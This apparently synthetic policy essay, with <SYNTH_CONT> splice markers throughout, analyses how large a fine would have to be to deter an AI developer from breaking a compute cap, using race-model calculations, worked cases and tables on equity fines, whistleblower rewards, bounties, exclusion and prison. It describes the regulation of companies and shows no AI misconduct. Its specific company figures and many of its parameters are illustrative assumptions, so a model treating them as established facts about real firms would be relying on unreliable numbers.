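Investors value Anthropic at about 23 times its yearly revenue, so a fine of 10% of yearly revenue equals about 0.4% of the company's value. Payments from future revenue are a compromise between the two kinds of fine. Paying 10% of revenue for ten years would cost the company $42 billion if it stops growing and $180 billion if it grows as investors expect. A founder who expects faster growth also expects to pay more.

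A fine in dollars still depends on someone's estimate of the company's value. If the market values a developer at $1.58 trillion but its founder believes it is worth $5 trillion, a fine of half the market value is $790 billion, or only about 16% of what the founder thinks the company is worth.

### Payment in new shares

A developer could pay by issuing new shares to the government. The law professor John Coffee proposed such "equity fines" in 1981, partly because large cash fines can harm a company's workers and customers. To give the government a share *s* of the company, a developer with *N* existing shares has to issue

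*N* · *s*/(1 − *s*)

new ones. If Anthropic has 13 billion shares, handing over 10% takes 1.4 billion new shares, and handing over half takes another 13 billion. The existing shareholders then own half as much of the company, but the company keeps its cash and can go on paying its staff and suppliers.

To pay a $400 billion fine in cash, Anthropic would probably have to raise several times what its record IPO brought in, just after investors learned of the violation. If the government accepts shares instead, nobody has to raise that money. The government may get less than the market price when it sells the shares, but deterrence depends on what the shareholders lose.

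A fine paid in shares also works when the founder and the market value the company differently. A founder who thinks the company is worth $5 trillion loses half of what they think their stake is worth, whatever the market price. The law also does not need to set a valuation date, which matters for a company whose market value can rise by more than half in eight days.

If the fine takes a share *s*, cheating is worth (1 + *g*)(1 − *ps*) times as much as complying, and the ceiling on *g* becomes *ps*/(1 − *ps*).

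| Share of the company taken | Ceiling on the gain at *p* = 15% | At *p* = 25% | At *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 14% |
| 50% | 8.1% | 14% | 33% |
| 90% | 16% | 29% | 82% |
| 100% | 17.6% | 33% | 100% |

A fine paid in new shares still cannot exceed the value of the whole company. It might not transfer control either, since Anthropic's co-founders would presumably keep the special share that gives them most of the votes. A founder who cares more about building transformative AI than about money would lose little, unless the law cancelled such voting rights.

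A government that owned half of a developer would profit if that developer won the race. It would have a financial reason to be lenient about the next violation, and rivals would suspect it of favouritism. Selling the shares quickly would limit this conflict of interest.

Employees who own shares would also pay part of the fine. Someone with $5 million of stock who reported a violation would lose $2.5 million if the government took half the company. A large fine could therefore discourage the people most likely to expose a violation, unless the law compensated them.

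### Whether a government would impose a ruinous fine

A threat to take a whole company deters its founder only if the founder believes the government would carry it out. By the time a court finds a violation, the company has already done the extra research. Punishing Anthropic, for example, would then immediately hurt the many large companies that use its models, the cloud companies that depend on its contracts, and the ordinary savers whose index funds hold its shares. A government worried about China would also hesitate to cripple one of its own leading AI developers.

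European law explicitly allows some of this leniency. In exceptional cases, the Commission may reduce a competition fine that would seriously threaten a company's survival. The AI Act requires fines to be proportionate as well as dissuasive, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them. However, over 90% of the value of the Commission's competition fines survived appeal, according to its factsheet on them.

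American courts might object too. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 without reporting it, and the government wanted to keep all of it. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that this would be grossly disproportionate to a reporting offence and so violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines. The court has not settled whether that ban protects companies. A developer fined for misreporting compute would argue that this is also a reporting offence, and the government would answer that it endangered far more people.

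A punishment can destroy a company, as Arthur Andersen's criminal conviction did in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. That case would make a careful prosecutor more reluctant to seek a similar penalty, especially for an offence that depends on how auditors classify research.

A larger fine can deter less than a smaller one if governments are less willing to impose it. Suppose the chance that the government imposes a fine falls in a straight line, from 100% for a negligible fine to zero for one that takes the whole company, and the other steps from detection to collection succeed half the time. A fine that takes a share *s* of the company's value then has an expected cost of 0.5 · (1 − *s*) · *s* of that value. The expected cost is highest, at 12.5%, when the fine takes half the company's value. A 90% fine has an expected cost of 4.5%, the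 same as a 10% fine. These figures depend on the assumed straight line, but any strong reluctance to ruin companies would make the most effective fine smaller than the largest one.

Governments are more likely to wipe out shareholders if the business can continue without them. In 2008 the US government took a 79.9% stake in the insurer AIG in return for rescuing it, and AIG went on serving its customers. A law that took a violator's shares could work similarly, and a founder would find it more credible than a threat to close the company. But the models, the chips and most of the researchers would stay together, so the company would keep its head start under its new owners.

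## Comparing the gain with the fine

At a sanction probability of 15%, a fine deters only if it is almost seven times the gain from violation. Many laws set fines well above that level. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example based on Indian data protection, in which complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year. Failing to protect data can bring a fine of up to 2.5 billion rupees, and the example adds 1 billion for reputational damage. At a probability of 15%, the expected loss is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying. The company would still comply if the probability were only 3%.

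Under a compute cap, the fine is smaller than the gain from breaking the cap. The EU AI Act's maximum fine for a developer with Anthropic's current revenue is about $2 billion, less than a sixtieth of the gain from the reference violation, so it would not deter even a developer that was certain to pay it.

### Three worked cases

Each case concerns a developer that is worth $1.2 trillion if it complies and has two equal rivals that keep the cap.

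The base case uses the reference violation, in which a head start of 4.1 months raises the developer's chance of winning a $1.8 trillion prize from 33.3% to 40.5%, an expected gain of $129 billion. The 15% sanction probability lies between the earlier estimates for weak enforcement (10%) and for outside auditors with periodic access (25%). It could fit a regulator that relies on company reports and well-protected whistleblowers.

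In the mild case, strong enforcement ends the violation early. A developer that spends 50% of its compute on capability research for about seven months, then returns to 25%, finishes one month ahead of its rivals. The sanction probability is 50%. (Spending 29% throughout would also bring a one-month head start, but a breach that small would be much harder to prove.)

The third case is a winner-take-all race in which cheating guarantees victory. The developer has no base value, so its $1.2 trillion comes entirely from a one-in-three chance of winning a $3.6 trillion prize.

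| | Mild case | Base case | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | $1.8 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $3.6 trillion |
| Chance of winning if it complies | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Chance of winning if it cheats | 35.0% | 40.5% | 100% |
| Gain from violation | $30 billion | $129 billion | $2.4 trillion |
| Sanction probability | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| **Break-even fine** | **$61 billion** | **$860 billion** | **$16 trillion** |
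| The same, as a multiple of the AI Act maximum | 30 | 420 | 7,800 |
| The same, as a share of the violator's value | 5% | 65% | 444% |
| Total loss deters if the sanction probability is above | 2.5% | 9.7% | 66.7% |

The violator's value includes the gain, because a court would be fining a company that has already improved its odds of winning. In the base case, the violator is worth $1.33 trillion, and the fine is 65% of that value. The fine is 72% of the $1.2 trillion that the developer was worth before it cheated.

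A company the size of Anthropic could pay the mild-case fine, which is less than a year's revenue. It could not pay in cash the $860 billion needed to deter the reference violation at a 15% chance of punishment. A fine that took the $131 billion Anthropic held in October would deter the violation only if the chance of punishment were at least 98%. Ten years of payments at 10% of growing revenue, worth about $180 billion today, would require a chance of at least 72%. Among the penalties considered so far, only a transfer of about two thirds of the company's shares would be large enough at a 15% chance. If the authorities could also take the gain away, the break-even fine at that chance would still be $730 billion.

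The reference violation gains the violator $129 billion, which is 9.7% of the $1.33 trillion they would lose if they lost the whole company. The threat of total loss therefore deters the violation only if the probability of sanction is above 9.7%. The assumed probability of 15% leaves some room for error, but not much. Even the threat of losing the whole company would not deter a founder who thinks the probability is 8%.

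No realistic penalty would deter cheating in the winner-take-all case. The break-even fine is $16 trillion, about half of US GDP. A developer that complies is worth $1.2 trillion, while one that cheats is worth $3.6 trillion unless the authorities take everything. Even under the strongest enforcement considered earlier, with a 50% probability of sanction, cheating would be worth $1.8 trillion on average, more than complying.

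All three cases include only the gain from better odds of winning. In Gan's model, including earlier arrival adds about $14 billion to the gain in the base case and raises the break-even fine to $950 billion. Including the added danger lowers both figures. A developer that accepts Gan's baseline risk of catastrophe gains only about $11 billion from the reference violation, and a fine of $71 billion, less than Anthropic held in cash in October, would deter it. The fine needed to deter the same violation is therefore either one that a large developer can pay or one that would take most of the company, depending on whether its founder believes that speed is dangerous.

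### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the next table changes one input of the base case. When that input is the prize, the base value stays at $600 billion and the company's value changes with the prize.

| Change to the base case | Gain | Break-even fine | Share of the violator's value | Total loss deters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $129 billion | $860 billion | 65% | 9.7% |
| Prize of $1 trillion | $72 billion | $480 billion | 47% | 7.1% |
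| Prize of $5 trillion | $358 billion | $2.4 trillion | 91% | 13.6% |
| Prize of $9 trillion | $644 billion | $4.3 trillion | 101% | 15.2% |
| Head start of 1 month | $30 billion | $200 billion | 16% | 2.5% |
| Head start of 2 months | $61 billion | $410 billion | 32% | 4.9% |
| Head start of 10.2 months | $331 billion | $2.2 trillion | 144% | 21.6% |
| Sanction probability of 5% | $129 billion | $2.6 trillion | 194% | 9.7% |
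| Sanction probability of 10% | $129 billion | $1.3 trillion | 97% | 9.7% |
| Sanction probability of 25% | $129 billion | $520 billion | 39% | 9.7% |
| Sanction probability of 50% | $129 billion | $260 billion | 19% | 9.7% |

Where the share is above 100%, no fine that the company can pay is large enough.

The $9 trillion prize comes from the earlier example of a founder who thinks transformative AI is much more likely than investors do. This founder would think the company was worth $3.6 trillion before cheating. With a 15% probability of sanction, taking all of the company's shares would almost deter the founder. A cash fine of $1.2 trillion, the company's market value, would be far too small, because its expected cost of $180 billion is less than a third of the founder's expected gain.

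If the penalty is losing the whole company, any sanction probability above 17.7% deters the company from seeking this head start, however large the prize is, because a larger prize also gives it more to lose. A regulator that could credibly threaten that penalty with a 20% chance of sanction would not need to know what transformative AI is worth.

A longer head start makes deterrence harder because it raises the gain from violating without making the complying company any more valuable. A violator at 50% would gain the 10.2 months shown in the table over rivals held to 10% of their compute. At that cap, a 15% sanction probability is too low for any fine to deter a violation. If lawmakers tightened the cap from 25% to 10%, they would have to raise the sanction probability above 21.6% before even the loss of the entire company could deter a violation.

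The head start affects the break-even fine only through its product with κ, Gan's measure of how strongly the market rewards early arrival. Doubling κ therefore has the same effect as doubling the head start, and raises the break-even fine to about $1.8 trillion. With κ at 0.01, the value Gan gets by assuming a 25% risk of catastrophe, the break-even fine is only $110 billion. κ is the least certain number in the calculation, and a regulator can do little to improve the estimate.

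At the other end of the range, a $2 billion fine with a 15% chance of being imposed offsets a gain of about $300 million. Under the base-case assumptions, a head start of roughly seven hours is worth that much.

Errors in several inputs multiply. With a $1 trillion prize, a one-month head start and a 50% sanction probability, the break-even fine is $34 billion. With a $5 trillion prize, a ten-month head start and a 10% probability, it is $9.2 trillion, about 270 times as much. None of these inputs is extreme on its own. The calculation still shows that a cap of 3% of revenue is too low, since even the $34 billion fine is 17 times that cap, but it is too imprecise to help lawmakers choose between a statutory fine of $500 billion and one of $2 trillion.

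### When a fine is too large

A regulator unsure of the right fine might choose the largest one. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) sets out Becker's argument for doing so. If the fine is below the maximum, the state can raise it, spend less on detection and keep the expected penalty the same. The argument weakens when courts make mistakes. Suppose a regulator investigates 30% of developers, and courts then acquit 40% of the guilty and convict 10% of the innocent. A violator has an 18% chance of being fined, and an honest developer has a 3% chance. Deterrence depends on the 15-point difference, so the reference violation again needs a fine of $860 billion.

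Cutting either error by ten percentage points would widen the difference to 18 points and lower the fine to about $720 billion. But reducing mistaken convictions has a further benefit because, as Polinsky and Shavell note, such convictions also discourage people from taking part in the regulated activity. That matters if developers can choose whether to join a scheme, as they can with an industry accord or an international agreement that leaves some countries outside.

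Let *M* be the value of membership to a developer, for instance through access to a market or through the restraint of its rivals. Let *K* be the cost of following the rules. As before, *p* and *p*₀ are the chances that a violator and an honest developer pay the fine. Staying outside is worth zero. Joining and following the rules is better than staying outside if

*M* − *K* − *p*₀*F* > 0,

and better than joining and cheating if

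(*p* − *p*₀)*F* > *G*.

The fine therefore has to lie inside a window:

***G*/(*p* − *p*₀) < *F* < (*M* − *K*)/*p*₀.**

A made-up example, with amounts in billions of dollars, shows how wide the window can be. Membership is worth 0.48 and following the rules costs 0.20. Cheating brings a competitive advantage of 0.35 and saves the 0.20, but hiding it costs 0.10, so *G* is 0.45. A violator has a 50% chance of being fined, and an honest member has a 6% chance. The lower limit on the fine is 0.45/(0.50 − 0.06) = 1.02, and the upper limit is (0.48 − 0.20)/0.06 = 4.67. A fine of $800 million would leave cheating profitable, and a fine of $5 billion would keep honest developers away.

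Better detection moves only the lower limit. If *p* falls to 25%, the window shrinks to between 2.37 and 4.67. Fewer mistakes widen the window at both ends, and halving *p*₀ to 3% gives 0.96 to 9.33. The window exists only if

*p*/*p*₀ > 1 + *G*/(*M* − *K*),

which in this example means that violators must be at least 2.6 times as likely to pay as honest members. With *p*₀ at 6%, that takes a sanction probability of almost 16%. At the 15% of the base case, no fine would work.

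Membership is also worth more when more developers join. Suppose *M* is 0.80 times the share of frontier capacity that the scheme covers, so the 0.48 above corresponds to 60% coverage. At 30% coverage, the upper limit drops to 0.67, below the lower limit of 1.02. The scheme must cover about a third of frontier capacity before any fine can both attract members and keep them honest, so it may have to start with several large developers at once.

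Gan's model of an agreement between two countries has a similar pair of limits, with the cost of monitoring in place of wrongful fines. Each country gains 1.5 by keeping the agreement instead of racing, so it will pay at most that much for monitoring. At Gan's assumed cost, the most they can achieve is a detection rate of 5.6% a month. Deterrence requires a rate of 3.2% at the start of a pause and 6.7% after two years, because the time available to catch a secret advance shrinks. The countries can sustain the agreement for almost 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, they could sustain it for almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, they would never sign. The monitoring cost is invented, but the example shows that parties may refuse an agreement that inspectors are technically able to enforce.

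For the compute cap, the window depends on what developers believe about the danger. Suppose that all three developers race at 50% unless all of them join, that *p* is 15% and that *p*₀ is 2%. In Gan's baseline, a cap of 25% raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 25% to 34%. That increase is worth about $310 billion to a developer worth $1.2 trillion under the cap, even after allowing for later profits. The same developer gains only $11 billion by cheating, so any fine above $82 billion deters it. The window's upper limit is far more than the developer could ever pay.

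A developer that sees no danger gains nothing from its rivals' restraint. Its odds of winning are the same whether everyone races or everyone slows down, and a four-month delay costs it about $12 billion. It would not join a voluntary scheme, however small the fine, unless membership brought some other advantage. Such a scheme would therefore attract the developers that least need deterring.

If a law binds every developer, a developer can avoid it only by moving abroad or giving up frontier development. Wrongful fines are still expensive. With *p*₀ at 2%, the break-even fine in the base case rises to $990 billion, and each honest developer loses $20 billion on average.

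Governments' reluctance to ruin a company puts another upper limit on effective fines. Under the earlier linear assumption about that reluctance, only fines between 26% and 74% of the violator's value would deter the reference violation.

### Mistakes that spoil the calculation

Several shortcuts give a break-even fine that looks plausible but is badly wrong. The table applies four of them to the base case.

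| Mistake | Gain used | Probability used | Break-even fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $129 billion | 15% | $860 billion |
| Counting the whole prize as the gain | $1.8 trillion | 15% | $12 trillion |
| Counting a $30 trillion market as the prize | $2.1 trillion | 15% | $14 trillion |
| Assuming that rivals cheat when the developer complies but not when it cheats | $245 billion | 15% | $1.6 trillion |
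| Treating the 15% as a yearly rate | $129 billion | 22% | $600 billion |

Counting the whole prize as the gain from cheating, instead of the value of the improved odds, makes the gain 14 times too high. That would suggest that no fine could work, when losing 65% of the company is enough to deter cheating. Using the company's market value as the gain is a related mistake, because most of that value does not depend on cheating.

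The $30 trillion addressable market is yearly spending, not profit. Readers can easily miss that it has been substituted for the prize, because both are in trillions of dollars.

The subtler mistake is to compare cases in which the rivals behave differently. A developer that keeps the cap while both rivals race at 50% has a 27% chance of winning, and a lone violator has a 40% chance. Comparing these suggests that violating the cap gains almost 14 percentage points, but the gain is only about half as large if the rivals do the same in both cases. Founders may make this mistake when they suspect that everyone else is cheating, and a regulator then has to deter the gain they imagine. Publishing audit results could correct the mistake.

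Mixing yearly and cumulative figures is a common error in writing about cartels. Boyer, Faye and colleagues (2019), in *Guiding Principles in Setting Cartel Sanctions*, warn against dividing many years of profits by the probability of detection in a single year. Take a cartel that earns $10 million a year for ten years and faces a 15% risk of detection each year. Its risk over the decade is 80%, so the break-even fine is $100 million divided by 0.80, or $125 million. Dividing by the yearly 15% would wrongly give $667 million. In the compute example, by contrast, the 15% already covers the whole violation, so treating it as a yearly rate makes the fine too small.

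The fine needed for deterrence can also depend heavily on the period over which the gain is counted. Cartel members repeatedly decide whether to continue, so a fine can also break up a cartel by making one more year unprofitable. In the example, this takes a fine of only $67 million ($10 million divided by 15%). Allain, Boyer and colleagues (2011), in *The Determination of Optimal Fines in Cartel Cases*, applied this reasoning to 64 European cartels that an earlier study had used to argue that fines were too low. With this reasoning and lower estimates of the cartels' overcharges, the fine needed for deterrence fell to a tenth or less of the earlier figure, and at least 56% of the actual fines were high enough to deter.

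In a race, considering shorter violations raises the fine needed for deterrence. Suppose the detection risk is constant while a violation lasts and totals 15% over 18 months. A developer could keep to the cap for the first year and then cheat, when it has four times as much compute to divert. In Gan's model, it would finish 2.4 months early after less than eight months of cheating. The gain is $74 billion, but the sanction probability is only 6.7%, so the break-even fine is $1.1 trillion instead of $860 billion. A developer that waited until month 18 would cheat for just three months, and even the loss of the whole company would not quite deter it. A fine set for the full violation would therefore not deter a developer that waited, unless auditors checked more often towards the end of the race or could still prove the breach from old records afterwards.

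## Ways to deter that do not rely on a larger fine

If lawmakers cannot raise the fine, they can make winning worth less, make punishment more likely, or threaten something other than money.

### Making victory worth less

Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give a large share of any extreme profits from transformative AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which enmity measures how much a developer minds losing to a rival. It focuses on a version where every developer knows how capable the others are. If the leader is ahead by Δ and enmity is *e*, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of one.

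Let τ be the share of the prize that the companies pledge. Let *d* measure how much they dislike giving it away, from zero if a donation is as good as keeping the money to one if it is as bad as a disaster. Whatever good the donation does, it does for winner and losers alike, so the clause lowers enmity to

*e* · (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.25, so without a pledge it would choose a safety level of 50%. If *d* is 0.5, pledging two thirds of the prize halves enmity, and the leader then prefers to be fully safe. Its expected payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.67, although it gives away most of the prize.

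Companies can also sign the clause before anyone knows who is ahead, though it takes effect only if every competitor signs. In the paper's main example, two companies with an enmity of 0.5 face a 23% risk of disaster. Pledging the whole prize removes the risk, and both companies are better off if *d* is below about 0.4. The clause becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous, and companies rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead.

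With a compute cap, the pledged share doesn't count toward the gain from breaking the cap, because good causes receive it whoever wins. In the base case, pledging half the prize cuts the gain from $129 billion to $64 billion and the break-even fine from $860 billion to $430 billion. In the mild case, the break-even fine falls from $61 billion to $30 billion. A clause limited to extreme profits would reduce the fine less, since much of a $1.8 trillion prize might fall below its threshold.

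The clause does not make deterrence easier in the winner-take-all case. A 90% pledge shrinks the gain from $2.4 trillion to $240 billion, but it also shrinks the company's value from $1.2 trillion to $120 billion. Because both shrink in the same proportion, a sanction that takes the company's entire value still deters only if its probability is above 66.7%. A winner might also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was a similar promise, and the company dropped it in 2025.

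Publishing research would also reduce the gain, because no developer could get ahead if all of them published their capability findings immediately. In Gan's baseline, a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the accumulated hazard (the sum of the monthly catastrophe rates) by at least 8.3 percentage points. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points, and another 0.5 arises because a developer bears only a third of the danger it adds. Immediate publication removes both, and developers then choose to spend 0.06% of their compute on capability research, the same share they would choose if they acted together.

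In practice, publication takes time, so a violator would keep part of its head start. If developers published everything within a month, a violator could gain at most a one-month lead, worth $30 billion in the base case, and the break-even fine would fall to $200 billion. In a winner-take-all race, however, even a one-month lead is enough to win, so publishing within a month would not reduce the violator's gain.

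However, a developer that hides its compute would be unlikely to publish what it learned from using it. It could read its rivals' findings and withhold its own, which might lengthen its lead. Publication would still help investigators, because they would have grounds to suspect a developer whose AI system was far better than the published research could explain. Gan also warns that foreign rivals would read the findings, an effect the model leaves out.

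A rule that binds every rival also weakens the motive to race, but the worked cases already assume that rivals comply, so such a rule doesn't change the figures in those cases. Requiring developers to use some of their compute for safety is no substitute, because they are still rewarded for speed. In Gan's model, when every developer must use 25% of its compute for safety, developers put all the rest into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%.

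A court could also take back part of the gain afterwards, for instance by ordering the violator to delete the models it trained illegally.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% were insiders. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and about half damaged their careers. At least 87% had moral motives and only 27% had financial ones, but few of the whistleblowers could have claimed a reward. The paper recommends paying AI whistleblowers a share of the fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already pays 10% to 30%, and the paper suggests that AI whistleblowers may need a larger share because they give up such lucrative careers.

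Even a fine too small to deter a developer can pay for a large reward. Ten percent of the $2 billion maximum fine for Anthropic under the AI Act would be $200 million, twice the signing bonuses that Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff.

Suppose 20 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report within 18 months is 26%. If a reward raises each person's annual chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 79%. With the middle estimates for attribution, proof, imposition and collection, the sanction probability then rises from 11% to 33%, and the break-even fine for the reference violation falls from $1.2 trillion to $390 billion. As before, this assumes the insiders decide independently.

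Rewards therefore matter most in the base case. The mild case already has a sanction probability of 50%, and the winner-take-all case needs more than rewards could plausibly achieve.

The best evidence that rewards deter comes from American health care. Under the False Claims Act, people who sue companies for defrauding the government receive part of the money recovered. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) estimates that $1.9 billion in settlements deterred nearly $19 billion of Medicare spending. Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025) has reservations about the method, which builds comparison groups from different time periods, but accepts the conclusion because the gains are so large and the costs so small. A settlement with one health care provider can deter the thousands of others that bill Medicare, but in a race between three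 AI developers, the first violation may decide the outcome.

Speed is also a problem with whistleblowing. In the cases where Beri and Baker could date the end of continuing misconduct, it had typically lasted about three years, twice as long as the race in Gan's model. Half of the whistleblowers first complained internally, which would give a founder time to destroy evidence.

Large rewards also attract weak claims. In PBS's *Whistleblowers win with False Claims Act, but does it actually deter fraud?*, the defence lawyer David Ogden argues that most cases under the Act are dismissed or abandoned because so many have no merit. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. Beri and Baker argue that false tips weaken deterrence only if they succeed, since a developer that expects a fine even if it complies has less reason to do so. They also want the reward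 to be smaller than the fine, because otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation, pay the fine and share the profit.

A violator could also pay insiders more to stay silent than the government would pay them to report. Paying each of 20 insiders $1 billion would cost $20 billion, less than a sixth of the gain in the base case. But every payment would create more evidence, and any of the 20 could later demand more money.

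American law does not yet offer much to AI employees who report wrongdoing. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes a federal bill that would protect insiders at frontier developers but could leave out contractors who test models. Tech Policy Press' *Congress can get AI whistleblower protection right on its first try* objects that current bills help people only after they have spoken, while confidentiality agreements scare employees into silence even when no court would enforce them. Another bill, summarised in Congress.wiki's *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, would reward tips about illegal chip exports with money from the resulting fines. Potential whistleblowers must also believe that promised rewards will be paid. According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), SEC payments to whistleblowers fell steeply to $60 million in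 the agency's 2025 financial year.

### Fine-insured bounties

In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes that everyone carry insurance against legal penalties. Anyone could gather evidence of a violation and bring the case to court as a private bounty hunter, and they would receive a bounty if they won. The insurer would pay the fine, so it would have a reason to watch its clients and charge risky ones more.

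The forum post *Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent* applies the idea to AI, in what it calls a "hare-brained scheme". Anyone who works on advancing AI would owe a $1,000 fine to whoever turns them in. On a team of 200, the first person to report the others would collect about $200,000, so nobody could trust their colleagues. Insurers could raise premiums for people who buy many AI chips, even without proof of wrongdoing.

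Insurance moves the wealth limit to the insurer rather than removing it. Hanson has in mind coverage of at least a few million dollars per person. A group of insurers might be able to cover the $61 billion fine in the mild case, but probably not the $860 billion fine in the base case.

Insurance also weakens deterrence unless the premium depends on what the developer does. With a fine of $860 billion, fair premiums would be $129 billion for a violator with a 15% chance of punishment and $17 billion for an honest developer with a 2% chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, both pay the same premium, so cheating costs nothing extra. To distinguish them, the insurer would need the same access to compute records as a government auditor.

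Hunters and insurers may prefer a private deal to a trial. If the fine is $61 billion and the bounty $6 billion, any secret payment between those amounts leaves both better off. Overcoming Bias' *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* points out that such deals are risky, because the hunter may be bluffing or recording the conversation, and other hunters may find the same evidence. Hanson would still ban them, along with most contact between hunters and insurers. But under that ban, a hunter who sees a violation coming can't sell the insurer a warning, and earns more by waiting until the violation has happened. In a race, that wait could give the violator several months of secret research.

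A bounty system that deters unsafe behaviour may also put its bounty hunters out of business. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that compete to oversee AI companies. Good oversight costs a regulator 1 unit and detects unsafe behaviour 60% of the time, while poor oversight costs nothing and detects nothing. Companies can see which kind they face and act safely only under good oversight.

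If the government pays regulators 1.2 units only when they catch a violator, good regulators earn nothing once companies behave safely, and each loses the 1 unit it spent on detection. They stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again. The paper's alternative, "vigilant incentives", pays every regulator 1.2 units but takes the money back from any that missed a violation. Good regulators then earn 0.2 units after costs, and poor ones earn nothing. This still requires the government to discover the violations that regulators missed. For a compute cap, vigilant payments would help keep detection high in the mild and base cases after violations had become rare. Whistleblowers don't depend on frequent violations for income, because they have salaries.

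### Slowing the violator down

Taking money from a company does little to deter it if the real reward comes at the end of the race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) shows this in a model where companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Unsafe companies work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but risk a disaster that destroys their earnings. If a company is caught developing unsafely, it loses its earnings for that round.

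In a short race, the final prize is worth 100 units per round and ordinary sales only 4. Companies then choose to be unsafe whenever the risk of disaster is below 78%, although at any risk above 33% they would be better off collectively if all were safe. This holds even when unsafe companies have a 50% chance of being detected in every round. Detection helps much more in a long race, where ordinary sales are worth more than the distant prize. A fine based on current revenue has the same weakness as losing one round's earnings.

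*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a sanction other than a fine, in which safe companies slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it or refusing to cooperate with it, and lose some speed themselves. If the sanction stops the rival completely, safe behaviour prevails across the whole range from 33% to 78%, even when the company imposing it loses just as much speed.

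Gan's contest shows how severe such a penalty must be for a compute cap. Let *w*₀ be the chance of winning after complying, *w*₁ the chance after an unpunished violation and *w*₂ the chance after punishment. The penalty deters if

*p* > (*w*₁ − *w*₀)/(*w*₁ − *w*₂).

| Penalty for a violator | Mild case: deters above | Base case: deters above | Winner-take-all: deters above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives 6 months after its rivals | 16% | 44% | 67% |
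| Arrives 12 months after its rivals | 9% | 30% | 67% |
| Cannot win at all, but keeps its base value | 5% | 18% | 67% |
| Loses the whole company | 2.5% | 9.7% | 67% |

Like the loss of the whole company, exclusion from the race can deter a founder regardless of the size of the prize. It also takes away whatever the founder values about being first, so it is a harsher penalty for founders who value winning more.

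A government could revoke a violator's licence to train frontier models, a power that Bova and colleagues list for their private regulators. It could also cut off the company's access to chips. That would be easiest with Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent most of their compute from a few suppliers, although the suppliers would lose revenue too. Cutting off customers is a weaker penalty. At Anthropic's current pace, losing half its customers for a year would cost it $34 billion in revenue, which is below the break-even fine even in the mild case.

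Exclusion works only if it comes before the race ends. If a case takes a year, only strong enforcement is likely enough to punish a violator in time, with a 33% chance compared with the 18% needed in the base case. Suspending developers immediately on early evidence would help, but it would also stop compliant developers more often. A 2% risk of wrongful exclusion would cost a compliant developer $12 billion on average.

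### Prison and personal liability

A founder has to serve a prison sentence personally, even if the company could pay the founder's fine. The cautious founder from the earlier example has $10 billion in shares and $280 million elsewhere. In the base case, a 15% chance of prison deters this founder if prison seems as bad as losing about half of that fortune.

In the winner-take-all case, the founder's shares triple in value, so to deter the founder, prison has to seem as bad as having only $8 million left. Many rich people would probably rather be free with $8 million than in prison with $10 billion, so prison could deter a violation that no fine can. It would not deter a founder who expects winning to put the company beyond the courts' reach, or one willing to go to prison to build transformative AI first.

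Making founders personally liable for financial penalties would achieve less. A court could recover what they made by selling shares, but their wealth would limit the penalty, just as a company's wealth limits its fine.

To get a prison sentence, prosecutors would have to prove that a particular person knew about the breach. If this lowered the chance of proof from 70% to 50%, a prison sentence would still follow 23% of the time under middle enforcement, because it doesn't have to be collected, unlike a fine. A founder could avoid blame by leaving the details to subordinates, but a law could make that harder by requiring the chief executive to sign the compute figures.

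Hanson considers prison terribly inefficient and prefers insured fines. Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes bounties against dangerous research, proposes jail only for offenders who cannot pay. No country has a compute cap, so the case for punishing violations with prison or the loss of a licence is still theoretical.

### Over-regulation

Strong sanctions can also prevent risks that are worth taking. In the model with a speed advantage of 1.5, unsafe development is better for the companies as a group when the risk of disaster is below 33%. Han and colleagues find that powerful sanctions that place little burden on whoever imposes them suppress unsafe development even in these cases. *Both Eyes Open* finds that a detection rate of around 60% best matches companies' choices to what is good for them as a group, and that a much higher rate makes them too cautious.

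Rewards for safe companies avoid this problem. In Han and colleagues' model, a safe company can speed up another safe company, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. If helping slows the giver by 1.5 units of speed and speeds up the receiver by 3, companies that help can outcompete unsafe ones at any disaster risk above 44%, while safe companies that don't help need a risk above 78%. But safe companies that accept help without giving any do even better, so few keep giving it, and sanctions usually work better than rewards. The paper recommends rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high. For a compute cap, a government could give companies that comply contracts or cheaper electricity. A reward that a violator loses if caught works like a fine of the same size, so it could matter in the mild case but would be far too small in the other two.

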